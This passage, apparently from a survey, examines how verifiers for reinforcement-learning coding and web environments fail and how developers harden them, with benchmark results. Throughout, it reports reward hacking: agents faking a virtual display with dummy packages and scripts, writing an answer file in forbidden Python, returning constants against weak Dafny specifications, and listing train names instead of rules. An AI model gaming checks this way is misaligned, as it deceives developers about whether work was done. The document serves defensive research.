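The clearest evidence that solvability matters for training comes from synthetic websites. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 sites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. They searched for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that would satisfy each task's success condition, and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

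The pages often looked fine even when the task could not be completed. In one shop, the agent had to buy a wireless mouse for under $30, but the product list showed a price of $24.99 and the product page showed $34.99. The add-to-cart button changed the page but not the stored cart, and no button could set the order's status to "placed", which the success condition required. This environment loads, and its verifier correctly returns 0 at the start, so the defect shows up only when someone looks for a sequence of actions that succeeds and cannot find one.

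Zhang and colleagues repaired the sites in a loop. Programs checked links and database fields, GPT-4 looked for contradictions and missing steps, and the system fixed the defects and checked again. This raised the share of executable tasks to 94.8%. Because the loop and the measurement used the same kind of search, they also ran a separately written search, which gave 92.9%, and replayed a sample of 240 tasks themselves, which gave 91.7%. Programmed rules alone raised the share only to 53.2%, so most of the improvement depended on using language models before training began.

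They then trained a small policy with PPO and tested it on three existing collections of web tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Training environments | WebArena tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 12.4 ± 2.4 | 29.6 ± 2.5 | 38.9 ± 2.8 |
| Checked and repaired, success reward only | 14.7 ± 2.5 | 37.2 ± 2.8 | 48.5 ± 3.1 |
| Checked and repaired, with added rewards for progress | 18.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 3.0 | 55.4 ± 3.1 |

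The middle row shows what checking and repair achieved without the progress rewards. The gains on WebShop and MiniWoB++ are well outside the intervals, while the gain on WebArena could be chance. In another experiment on held-out synthetic sites, Zhang and colleagues removed only the check for impossible tasks. The share of executable tasks fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the trained policy's success rate from 58.7% to 38.5%.

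The effect may differ in size under GRPO. The PPO setup subtracted a small penalty from the reward for each step, so even an impossible task could change the policy. Under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, an impossible task gives no training signal, so it would mainly waste computing time, which is still considerable if half the tasks are impossible.

### Repeatable verdicts

For the last check, the developer resets the environment, reruns the verifier on the initial state and the reference solution, and requires the same verdicts every time. As in training, the reset removes anything left over from the previous run.

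The duration function always gives the same output for the same input, so if verdicts on the same repair differ, the cause must be outside the function. A time limit of a few milliseconds could fail a correct repair on a busy machine. If the verifier downloads a package before each run, a correct repair scores 0 during a network outage. A test that depends on the clock is harder to detect, because ten runs within the same minute will give the same verdict even if the test starts failing after midnight. Spreading the runs over different days and machines, and including some with a changed clock and no network, helps reveal these problems.

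A verifier also needs a way to report that it could not reach a verdict. If it can return only 0 or 1, a crashed sandbox looks like a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues' kernel verifier has separate exit codes for an ordinary failure, a missing speed baseline and an altered one, and it retries failed speed measurements up to three times. Some reference models contain random starting weights. If the candidate starts with different weights, even a perfect kernel gives different outputs, and no change to the kernel can fix that, so the verifier compares the weights first and reports a mismatch separately. However, it reports any failure to launch a kernel as a compilation error, so a fault in the chip could still count against the agent.

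To make results repeatable, Zhou and colleagues fix the random seeds, lock the chip's frequency and discard five warm-up runs before measuring speed. Numerical outputs can still differ slightly between correct kernels, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A wide tolerance makes verdicts more stable, partly because it accepts more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found the usual open-source tolerance loose enough to pass some incorrect kernels. For a true value of 1, it accepts anything within 0.02, while their own limit for 32-bit numbers is about 0.0011.

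Repetition finds frequent failures quickly and rare ones slowly. If a test fails a correct solution with probability $f$ on each run, and the runs are independent, it survives $n$ runs without a failure with probability

$$(1-f)^n$$

For a test that fails 5% of the time, ten runs give $0.95^{10}=0.60$. The developer would miss the problem more often than not.

| Failure rate per run | Chance of surviving ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
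|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 299 |

Rare failures add up when a task has many tests. The median *ProgramBench* task has 770 tests, and a submission must pass all of them to count as solving the task. If each test failed at random once in a thousand runs, a perfect program would pass the whole suite only 46% of the time. Ten runs of the suite would almost certainly produce a failure, but they would expose only about eight of the unreliable tests, and removing those eight would raise the pass rate only to 47%. The developer therefore has to find the common cause instead of deleting the tests that happened to fail.

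Shen and colleagues repeated runs in 80 held-out environments, ten from each of eight problem families. In each environment, they ran three fixed strategies (the optimal solution, the default and doing nothing) twice, each time from a fresh state, for 480 runs in total. No run crashed, all 240 pairs of results agreed, and no result exceeded the optimum calculated in advance. Comparing results with that optimum can expose errors in an environment's rules that repetition would miss, because a wrong rule gives the same wrong result every time.

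The audit is better evidence about the generator than about any one environment. If a result changed at random in 5% of runs, two runs would disagree only about 10% of the time, so one agreeing pair is weak evidence that an environment is stable. But if such instability had been common, some of the 240 pairs would very probably have disagreed. The audit left out three of the eleven problem families because the replay program could not run them. One of them, negotiation, was among the three families Shen and colleagues used for training.

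### Two bad verifiers that pass all four checks

A verifier can pass all four checks and still be useless. Here are two for the duration task, where `INITIAL` and `REFERENCE` hold the text of the original function and of the hidden repair:

```python
def only_reference(source):
    return int(source == REFERENCE)

def anything_new(source):
    return int(source != INITIAL)
```

Both programs load without errors. Both return 0 for the initial code and 1 for the reference, since the two texts differ. Neither depends on chance, the clock or the network, so repeated runs always agree. On other submissions, they give opposite verdicts:

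| Submission | Correct? | Three tests | `only_reference` | `anything_new` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial code | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference solution | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A correct repair written differently | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored answers for the three tests | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A function that always returns 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To express this as error rates, let $P(C)$ and $P(W)$ be the probabilities that the policy submits a correct or a wrong solution, and let $P(s^*)$ and $P(s_0)$ be the probabilities that it submits exactly the reference or exactly the initial code. Then `only_reference` has a false negative rate of

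$$1-\frac{P(s^*)}{P(C)}$$

and `anything_new` has a false positive rate of

$$1-\frac{P(s_0)}{P(W)}$$

A verifier can pass all four checks while rejecting every correct solution except the reference and accepting every wrong one except the initial code. A policy will rarely reproduce the reference character for character or submit the initial code unchanged, so the verifier's false-rejection and false-acceptance rates would both be close to 1. The checks therefore set no useful limit on either error rate, and repeating them doesn't help because each run tests the same two submissions.

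A developer would probably notice the problems with `only_reference` and `anything_new` soon after sampling some rollouts, because almost every attempt would fail under the first and pass under the second. GRPO would then get almost no learning signal. The script that searched the Scala source files is more dangerous because its pass rate can look normal, even though it accepts a broken patch that contains the expected code patterns and rejects a working patch written another way. The three duration tests have a milder form of the same problem, since they accept the function with stored answers.

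To estimate the error rates, the developer needs more submissions already known to be correct or incorrect. *VerifierBench* (2026), for instance, scores verifiers on valid variants, ordinary errors and attacks as well as on the reference solution. For the duration task, one wrong function that stores the three expected answers is enough to show that the tests need another input.

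## Rejecting wrong solutions

A fourth test for the duration task could catch the function with stored answers and still miss the next wrong repair. This one assumes that whenever hours and minutes appear together, the minutes are 30:

```python
def to_seconds(text):
    size = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    if "h" in text and "m" in text:
        return int(text.split("h")[0]) * 3600 + 1800
    return int(text[:-1]) * size[text[-1]]
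```

This function passes all three tests because 3600 + 1800 = 5400 is the right answer for "1h30m". But it also returns 5400 for "1h15m", when the right answer is 4500. Testing "1h15m" would expose both this function and the stored answers, while testing "2h30m" would expose only the stored answers.

Developers can run the one reference solution, but they can't run every wrong program, because anyone can make another by changing a correct function's output for one duration that no test contains. Random tests often miss errors that affect few inputs. If the developer drew the minutes at random from 0 to 59, a single test would catch the function above 59 times out of 60. But a function that fails only on zero minutes, as in "2h0m", would pass ten such tests 85% of the time. Developers therefore collect wrong solutions that a policy might plausibly submit, and add tests that those solutions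 fail.

### Hidden tests and deliberate mistakes

The simplest precaution is to hide some tests from the agent until scoring, since a function with stored answers works only on inputs its writer knew. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) compared two verifiers on 20 programs, 16 of them wrong, for four small coding tasks. One verifier ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. It accepted all 16 wrong programs. The other added hidden tests and required exact return values. It rejected all 16 and accepted the four correct programs. Ray chose the programs to illustrate known faults, so the counts don't show how often a policy would write such code.

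Hiding a test from the policy doesn't make the test better at rejecting wrong solutions. The function that assumes 30 minutes would pass a hidden test of "2h30m", and training would reinforce it.

Mutation testing helps find inputs missing from the tests. The developer makes a small change to the reference solution, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on the altered program, called a mutant. If the mutant passes, the developer looks for an input that it gets wrong and adds that input as a test. In the duration task, changing the value of "s" from 1 to 2 produces a mutant that passes all three tests, because none of them contains seconds. A test requiring "20s" to return 20 catches this mutant.

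Measuring coverage (which lines of code the tests execute) would not have revealed this gap, because the tests execute the line that sets the value of "s" but never check its effect. One complication of mutation testing is that some mutants are still correct. For example, reordering the entries in the table of units doesn't change the program's behavior, and a test written to reject that mutant would also reject correct repairs.

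### Wrong patches written by a model

Swapping symbols rarely produces the kind of mistake an agent makes in a large repository. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore used GPT-5 to write the mutants for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote extra tests for each task, including tests for relevant lines that the existing ones never ran. It then introduced subtle errors into the reference patch. A majority vote of three model judgments decided whether each mutant concerned the reported bug and whether it was still correct. The model then added tests to reject the wrong mutants that had passed and loosened the tests that had rejected correct ones.

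Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them, about 20%, failed the new ones. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be converted to text first, but the original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it.

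The 20% is the share of passing patches that were wrong according to the new tests, not a false positive rate. It comes from ordinary submissions, so agents made these errors without being asked to attack the tests.

Most of the improvement came from the first, simplest step. GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. However, when Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, they found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before computing the main results. They call the 10.6% a false negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that it is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches rejected.

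Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks accept a wrong patch. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches intended to change a program's behavior incorrectly while still passing its tests. Rajan applied each patch inside the task's container, ran the project's own tests, and flagged the task if at least one patch passed.

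The 28.5% is 14 of 49 tasks. Nine accepted a wrong patch in the first round, and five more did after two further rounds in which the model could learn from its failures. Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, another collection of software tasks. Four gave no usable result, and 4 of the remaining 16 accepted a wrong patch with only one attempt per task.

The samples are small, with standard 95% intervals of 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench Verified sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, Django and the astronomy library astropy, so it may not represent the others. More attempts could only have raised the counts. However, the container run confirms only that a patch passes the tests, so some patches counted as wrong may be correct if the model didn't follow its instructions.

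Rajan then looked at 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that humans rated equally difficult, the submissions scored 14.14 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on the others (95% interval 11.80 to 16.48). The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions. Rajan concludes that, in practice, models submit wrong patches that pass on these tasks.

That conclusion is plausible, but the narrow interval overstates the evidence for it. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so adding submissions doesn't make up for having so few tasks. The 14 points correspond to about two of the 14 flagged tasks. The flagged tasks may also be easier in ways the human ratings missed, or their looser tests may accept correct patches that stricter tests would wrongly reject. Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested the submitted patches directly.

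### A model's new tests also need checking

Rajan also tried to repair 11 of the weaker tasks by having a model write tests to reject the wrong patches. A model judge read each new test to assess whether it would work, and classified 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired.

When Rajan ran eight of the 24 tests the judge had approved, only one worked as intended. Six failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected a correct repair. One of the six was written as if Django's `escape()` turned HTML codes into ordinary characters, when it does the reverse. The eighth test could not run as the model had written it.

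Rajan then added a program that ran each new test on the reference solution before the judge saw it. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. The judge never read those 65, so the evidence that it would have missed such faults comes from the six it had already approved. When the model could retry after a failure, the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, compared with the 3 it would have repaired without retries.

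Even then, the judge relied on reading to decide whether a new test would catch the wrong patch. A developer can check this by running the test on both the reference solution, where it should pass, and the wrong patch, where it should fail.

### Attack-and-repair loops

Repairing a verifier once is often not enough, because a task may have several unrelated weaknesses. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that needs a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed the verifier by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Blocking one of these exploits would have left the other two. Attacking models passed 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) without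 doing the work.

Their loop alternates attacks with repairs:

1. An attacking model gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code.
2. If it succeeds, a second model edits the verifier to reject that attack.
3. A third model attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the edit only if this attempt passes.
4. The attacker starts again on the edited verifier, for up to ten rounds or until all three of its attempts fail.

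Repairs to shared test code can also spread to other tasks. The loop used Gemini 3 Flash, and Zhong and colleagues tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the verifier. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the stronger model's attacks succeeded 39% of the time before the repairs and 17% afterward. With hints based on published attacks, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

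The repairs also reduced the pass rate of honest attempts from 76% to 65%. The third model did not prevent this drop, because one honest success shows only that the verifier still accepts one kind of solution.

On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast accelerator kernels, Zhong and colleagues replaced the third model with the reference solution to save computation. The final verifier then rejected every honest kernel in their evaluation because the repairs had disabled the usual way of loading custom kernel code, which the reference solution never used. After a model relaxed two of the defenses, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest kernels and still rejected all the test attacks.

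Some tasks can't be repaired this way. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

A follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved grading into a separate sandbox, which mainly protects against interference with the grader. It also made each repair pass a review and a replay of known correct solutions, as well as a new honest attempt. GPT-5.6-Luna ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked them. The table gives success rates per attempt, in percent, before and after the whole procedure:

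| Attacker | Without hints | Reading the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |

The honest pass rates barely changed, so the earlier loss of correct solutions can be avoided. Repeating the rounds also helped. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 attacks and made a single repair with the same validation, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts when it could read the code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop.

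Still, an attacker that reads the code succeeds about half the time. A policy in training normally can't read the verifier, so its first attempts should succeed about as often as those in the column without hints. But it makes far more attempts than these attackers did, and each success makes similar attempts more likely.

### Fuzzing, and what sixty rejected attacks show

Fuzzing tests the verifier without an agent. The developer starts with tasks whose answers are known and uses a program to generate many faulty submissions for each category of error. In Ray's mathematics tests, for example, some submissions mentioned the right number but ended with a different final answer. A permissive verifier and a strict one then score every submission. Cases that the permissive verifier accepts and the strict one rejects show the developer where to look for a bug.

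Ray deliberately built bugs into three permissive verifiers. They accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. These rates depend on the bugs and cases Ray selected, so they don't estimate how often real verifiers fail. The successive fixes are more informative. The permissive mathematics verifier took the first number in the response and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. For tool calls, the largest improvement came from checking the values of the arguments, which reduced the number of wrong calls accepted from 374 to 187 out of 500.

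Ray also ran a simple search that kept and varied the response templates that earned the most reward. With the permissive mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the responses. Ray did not train a language model in this experiment, but it shows how little search is needed to find a particular mistake that the reward favors.

Ray then tested existing open-source software. The checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics submissions. All ten mentioned the expected value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the task requires. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy rejected all 60. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so the result does not show whether it would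 catch a wrong value in a well-formed call.

The SymPy result is the kind that a developer hopes for, but its statistical meaning is limited. The calculation for unreliable tests applies here too, with $f$ now the probability that the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong solution. If it rejects $n$ independent examples in a row, the upper limit on $f$ at 95% confidence is

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

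If a verifier rejects 60 out of 60 wrong solutions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate at which it accepts wrong solutions is 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 rejections in a row. A rate of 1% would be compatible with Ray's result. In a run the size of Microsoft's ThinkingBox training, with 7,200 rollouts, a verifier with that rate would reward 36 wrong rollouts if half of all rollouts were wrong.

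The limit also holds only if the 60 attacks are independent samples of the wrong solutions that matter. If they were ten variations on each of six ideas, and the verifier always gave the same result for variations on the same idea, the developer would have tested only six independent cases. The limit would then be 39%, and it would not cover wrong solutions based on a seventh idea.

On KernelBench, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49 attacks without hints succeeded after the repairs, which puts an upper bound of about 6% on their success rate. But Zhong and colleagues generated those attacks once and rescored the same kernels after each repair, so the attacker never adapted to the new verifier. The attacker inside the loop, which could read the code, was still finding new ways to fool the verifier when the run ended after 14 rounds.

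### Restating the problem

It is sometimes possible to reject a whole class of wrong answers without listing them. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones travel east. In a simple case, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. These are two possible answers:

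```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
eastbound(train0).
```

The first line states the rule that any train with a red car goes east. The second lists the eastbound train. A verifier that checks the directions of the given trains accepts both.

Helff and colleagues therefore check the same answer again after renaming every train and car but leaving their colors and other properties unchanged. The rule still gives the right directions, but the list fails because it uses a train name that no longer exists. The second check also caught some lists written in the form of rules, including one from GPT-5 that named particular cars.

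On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 184 answers that passed only the first check, GPT-5 mini gave 59 at high reasoning effort, and GPT-5 gave one. Models that Helff and colleagues classified as not trained with RLVR gave none, though for closed models this classification was presumed. Two versions of Olmo 3 that were trained with RLVR also gave none, so RLVR doesn't always produce this behavior.

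Helff and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary check as the reward, the scores on the two checks diverged after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The gap stayed near zero for the copy rewarded on the renamed puzzles. The experiment covers one small model and one type of puzzle.

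Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. If the red car in the example were also the only long car, the rule "a train with a long car goes east" would pass both checks even if color was the real cause. To reject it, the developer needs to add a train with a long blue car or a short red one.

The duration task allows a similar check. "1h15m" and "75m" are the same duration, so a correct function must return the same number for both. The function that assumes 30 minutes returns 5400 and 4500, so the developer can detect the error without knowing which answer is right. But a function that always returns 0 would pass, so the developer still needs some tests with known answers.

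### Requirements missing from the verifier

Some false positives occur because the verifier never checks part of the instruction. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a background program to archive log files. The program must be written in C, call a filter through `popen()`, use Linux's `inotify` feature to detect new files, and save its state with an atomic rename so other programs never read a half-written file. The verifier checks for a running process called `archiver`, the output files, and the correct counts before and after a new file arrives. It doesn't check the language or any of the three mechanisms.

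Adding more log files to the test wouldn't help, because a Python program that repeatedly scans the directory could give the right counts for all of them. A developer could inspect the program's source and record its system calls. If the mechanism matters only because of its effect, a behavioral test would be better. For the atomic rename, another process could read the state file continuously and fail the submission if it ever finds incomplete data. Otherwise, the developer should drop the requirement from the instruction.

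In another task, an agent exploited such a gap. The instructions required a C++ program to calculate the fastest route between data centers and prohibited a separate Python solution. The C++ program kept timing out, so the agent used Python to write the answer file. The verifier checked that the C++ program existed and that the answer file was correct, but never ran the program, so the agent earned full reward. The verifier would have caught this if it had deleted the answer file and run the C++ program before checking the result.

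Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for such defects in TMax, a pool of about 14,400 synthetic command-line environments. The model read each instruction, verifier and environment setup without running them, and classified a weak verifier as the main defect in 40.4% of the environments. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed a sample of 120 environments without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. It found a defect in 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had labeled defective, but the two models chose the same category for only 22.5% of the sample, so the 40.4% figure is an uncertain estimate of how common weak verifiers are. Of the 15 environments that GPT-5.4 had labeled clean, Opus 4.8 agreed on only 6, so passing this kind of review is poor evidence that a verifier is sound.

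### Proof checkers

A proof checker can avoid the sampling problem. The developer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and the checker accepts the program only if it can prove that the statement holds for every permitted input. For the duration task, a specification could require $3600h + 60m$ seconds for any number of hours $h$ and minutes $m$. The function that assumes 30 minutes would then fail even if no one thought to test "1h15m".

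A proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification requires only that the result never be negative, a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that models trained with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, earned full reward by returning constants that satisfied weak specifications. In other tasks, the supplied code included a helper function that already solved the problem, and the model just called it.

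Models often write weak specifications. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), only 35.6% of the specifications that passed a proof checker scored at least 0.75 on both the correctness and completeness of their stated results, and 25.7% scored zero on every measure. Some passed because their input conditions excluded every valid input, leaving nothing to prove. *VerusEval* (2026) describes the same gap for Rust programs, where the checker compares the code with the specification but nothing checks that the specification matches what the developer wanted.

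*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports that Dafny accepted 99.1% of a model's solutions to the HumanEval programming problems, but only 1.9% had proofs tied to a predicate or function defined in the specification. The second check is based on the form of the code, so failing it doesn't prove that a specification is weak. A developer could write a complete requirement directly, without defining a separate predicate.

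A policy can also weaken the specification or add a statement telling the checker to assume what it was supposed to prove. The reward in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both. The developer supplies the specification, and a program checks that the submission leaves it unchanged and contains no forbidden assumptions. A complete proof that passes these checks scores between 2 and 3, and a partial one between 0 and 1. A proof that succeeds only after changing the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores −2 or less. After training, the share of held-out DafnyBench programs that the model could write and prove rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

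This audit protects the specification from the policy, but it can't detect gaps in the original specification. Ma and colleagues also trained on SWE-Proof, where the proof is about a separate Python model of a bug fix's intended behavior. The trained system proved all the held-out programs, but when it also had to write the repository patches, 72.5% of the patches passed the projects' withheld tests.

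## Accepting correct solutions that differ from the reference

A verifier is over-strict if it rejects correct solutions for differing from the reference in a way the instruction allows. Suppose the reference solution to the duration task splits the text in a helper function called `split_units`, and the developer wrote these hidden tests with that solution in view:

```python
from durations import to_seconds, split_units

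def test_split():
    assert split_units("1h30m") == [(1, "h"), (30, "m")]

def test_total():
    assert to_seconds("1h30m") == 5400
```

`split_units` does not appear in the instruction. An agent that rewrites `to_seconds` correctly without that helper fails both tests, because the import on the first line crashes and `test_total` never runs. The task still passes the checks on the initial state and the reference solution, because the original code fails the tests and the reference passes them.

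To find this fault, someone has to submit a correct solution that doesn't copy the reference. Attacking the verifier doesn't reveal it, because these tests reject the function with stored answers, the function that assumes 30 minutes, and almost anything else without the helper. A verifier that rejects every submission also blocks every attack, so a developer who counts only successful attacks will see each over-strict check as an improvement. A low pass rate doesn't reveal the fault either, since hard tasks also have low pass rates.

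### Over-strict tests in software collections

Most software tasks use tests from the pull request (the proposed code change) that fixed the original bug. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to define a standard that any correct solution would meet.

Human screening removes only some of these tests. For the benchmark announced in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which covered 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The audit found material flaws in the tests or description of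 59.4% of them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, but the audit did not cover the other 362.

In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description never names. In another 26, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One of these tasks describes only one of the three bugs fixed by a pull request to the algebra library SymPy, but its tests cover all three. The remaining seven had other flaws.

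Tests that require details missing from the task description favor a model that has memorized the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the idea that Django might have added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests were too weak.

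Training collections have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from GitHub. Two models read every assertion that a fix has to satisfy. If either suspected that an assertion could reject a correct fix, coding agents wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the detail the assertion checked, and ran the tests on it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable.

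Whether a fix is reasonable is a judgment, so two of the researchers labeled a sample of assertions without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of the 45 assertions the models had flagged tested a detail that the issue and the repository left open. Of the 30 assertions the models had cleared, one researcher said this of only three and the other of only one. So the 55% may be somewhat too high, but the models were clearly finding real faults.

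*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 17,861 tasks that came from three other collections and had passed the initial-state and reference checks. For each task, an agent wrote correct patches that differed from the reference and plausible patches that were wrong, then scored them with the program used in training. The agent classified 17.6% of the tasks as over-restrictive and 30.0% as too loose. The result differs from SWE-Gym's partly because *Arctic-SWE* puts tasks whose issue merely omits a legitimate requirement in a separate category.

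### What a policy learns from over-strict tests

Tests that reject every fix the policy is likely to write give no training signal. If they reject only some correct fixes, correct fixes receive different advantages because of an arbitrary detail, and the policy learns that detail.

One SWE-Gym task asks for a warning when a user of the data library pandas passes JSON text directly to a function. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original project. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, and four others failed only the wording test. By the usual formula, the two would have advantages of +1.73 and the four −0.58, although all six did what the issue asked.

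In another task, the issue specifies that one function should return its results in pages, but a test also requires this of a second function. Of 40 training attempts, 30 failed only that test. Only one attempt changed the second function, and it was the only one rewarded.

Zhang and colleagues found over-strict tests in 74% of the tasks that their untrained model never solved in eight attempts, and in 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks would help little, because they almost never produced mixed rewards. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of all groups with mixed rewards, and a filter on pass rates keeps them.

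To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets had matching difficulty. The filtered set replaced never-solved tasks with easier ones. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved a task from repositories not used in training:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
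| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

The gains from individual runs on original and audited tasks overlapped on each benchmark, but when averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The audit also replaced impossible tasks with hard ones that the model could learn from, so the gain doesn't come only from removing misleading rewards.

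### When models write the verifiers

Many training pipelines now use models to write verifiers. *VerifierBench*, published in October 2026, measures how well models do this. A model receives the same instruction and environment as a solver, but no reference solution, and writes a program that returns pass or fail. The benchmark then runs that program on hidden submissions whose correct verdicts are known.

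The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. In 95, the verifier checks which functions an agent called and with what arguments. In 80 it checks an agent's interactions or the resulting state, and in 47 it checks a code patch. The 4,993 hidden submissions include 222 reference solutions and 1,344 valid variants, which change the presentation or reach the goal another way. The other 3,427 are wrong; 2,629 contain ordinary errors and 798 are attacks on the verifier.

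The main score is a normalized form of balanced accuracy:

$$\text{score}=\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-100$$

TPR is the percentage of valid submissions that the verifier accepts, and TNR is the percentage of invalid submissions that it rejects. Both are averaged over tasks. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. A crash or timeout earns no credit.

All 19 models accepted valid submissions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. These seven include the best and worst result in each of the first three columns:

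| Model | Valid accepted (TPR) | Invalid rejected (TNR) | Score | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5 | 96.3 | 52.9 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 79.2 | 44.8 | 10.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

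Verifiers accepted an average of 79.2% of valid submissions on function-call tasks, 40.2% on code tasks and only 27.7% on state tasks. A verifier that rejects attacks can still reject most valid submissions. On the state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks but only 23.0% of the valid submissions.

Among nine models with detailed records, 87.9% to 96.0% of wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every submission for their task. A developer with a reference solution would catch every such verifier by running it once on that solution, so the headline rates overstate wrongful rejections for a pipeline that makes this check.

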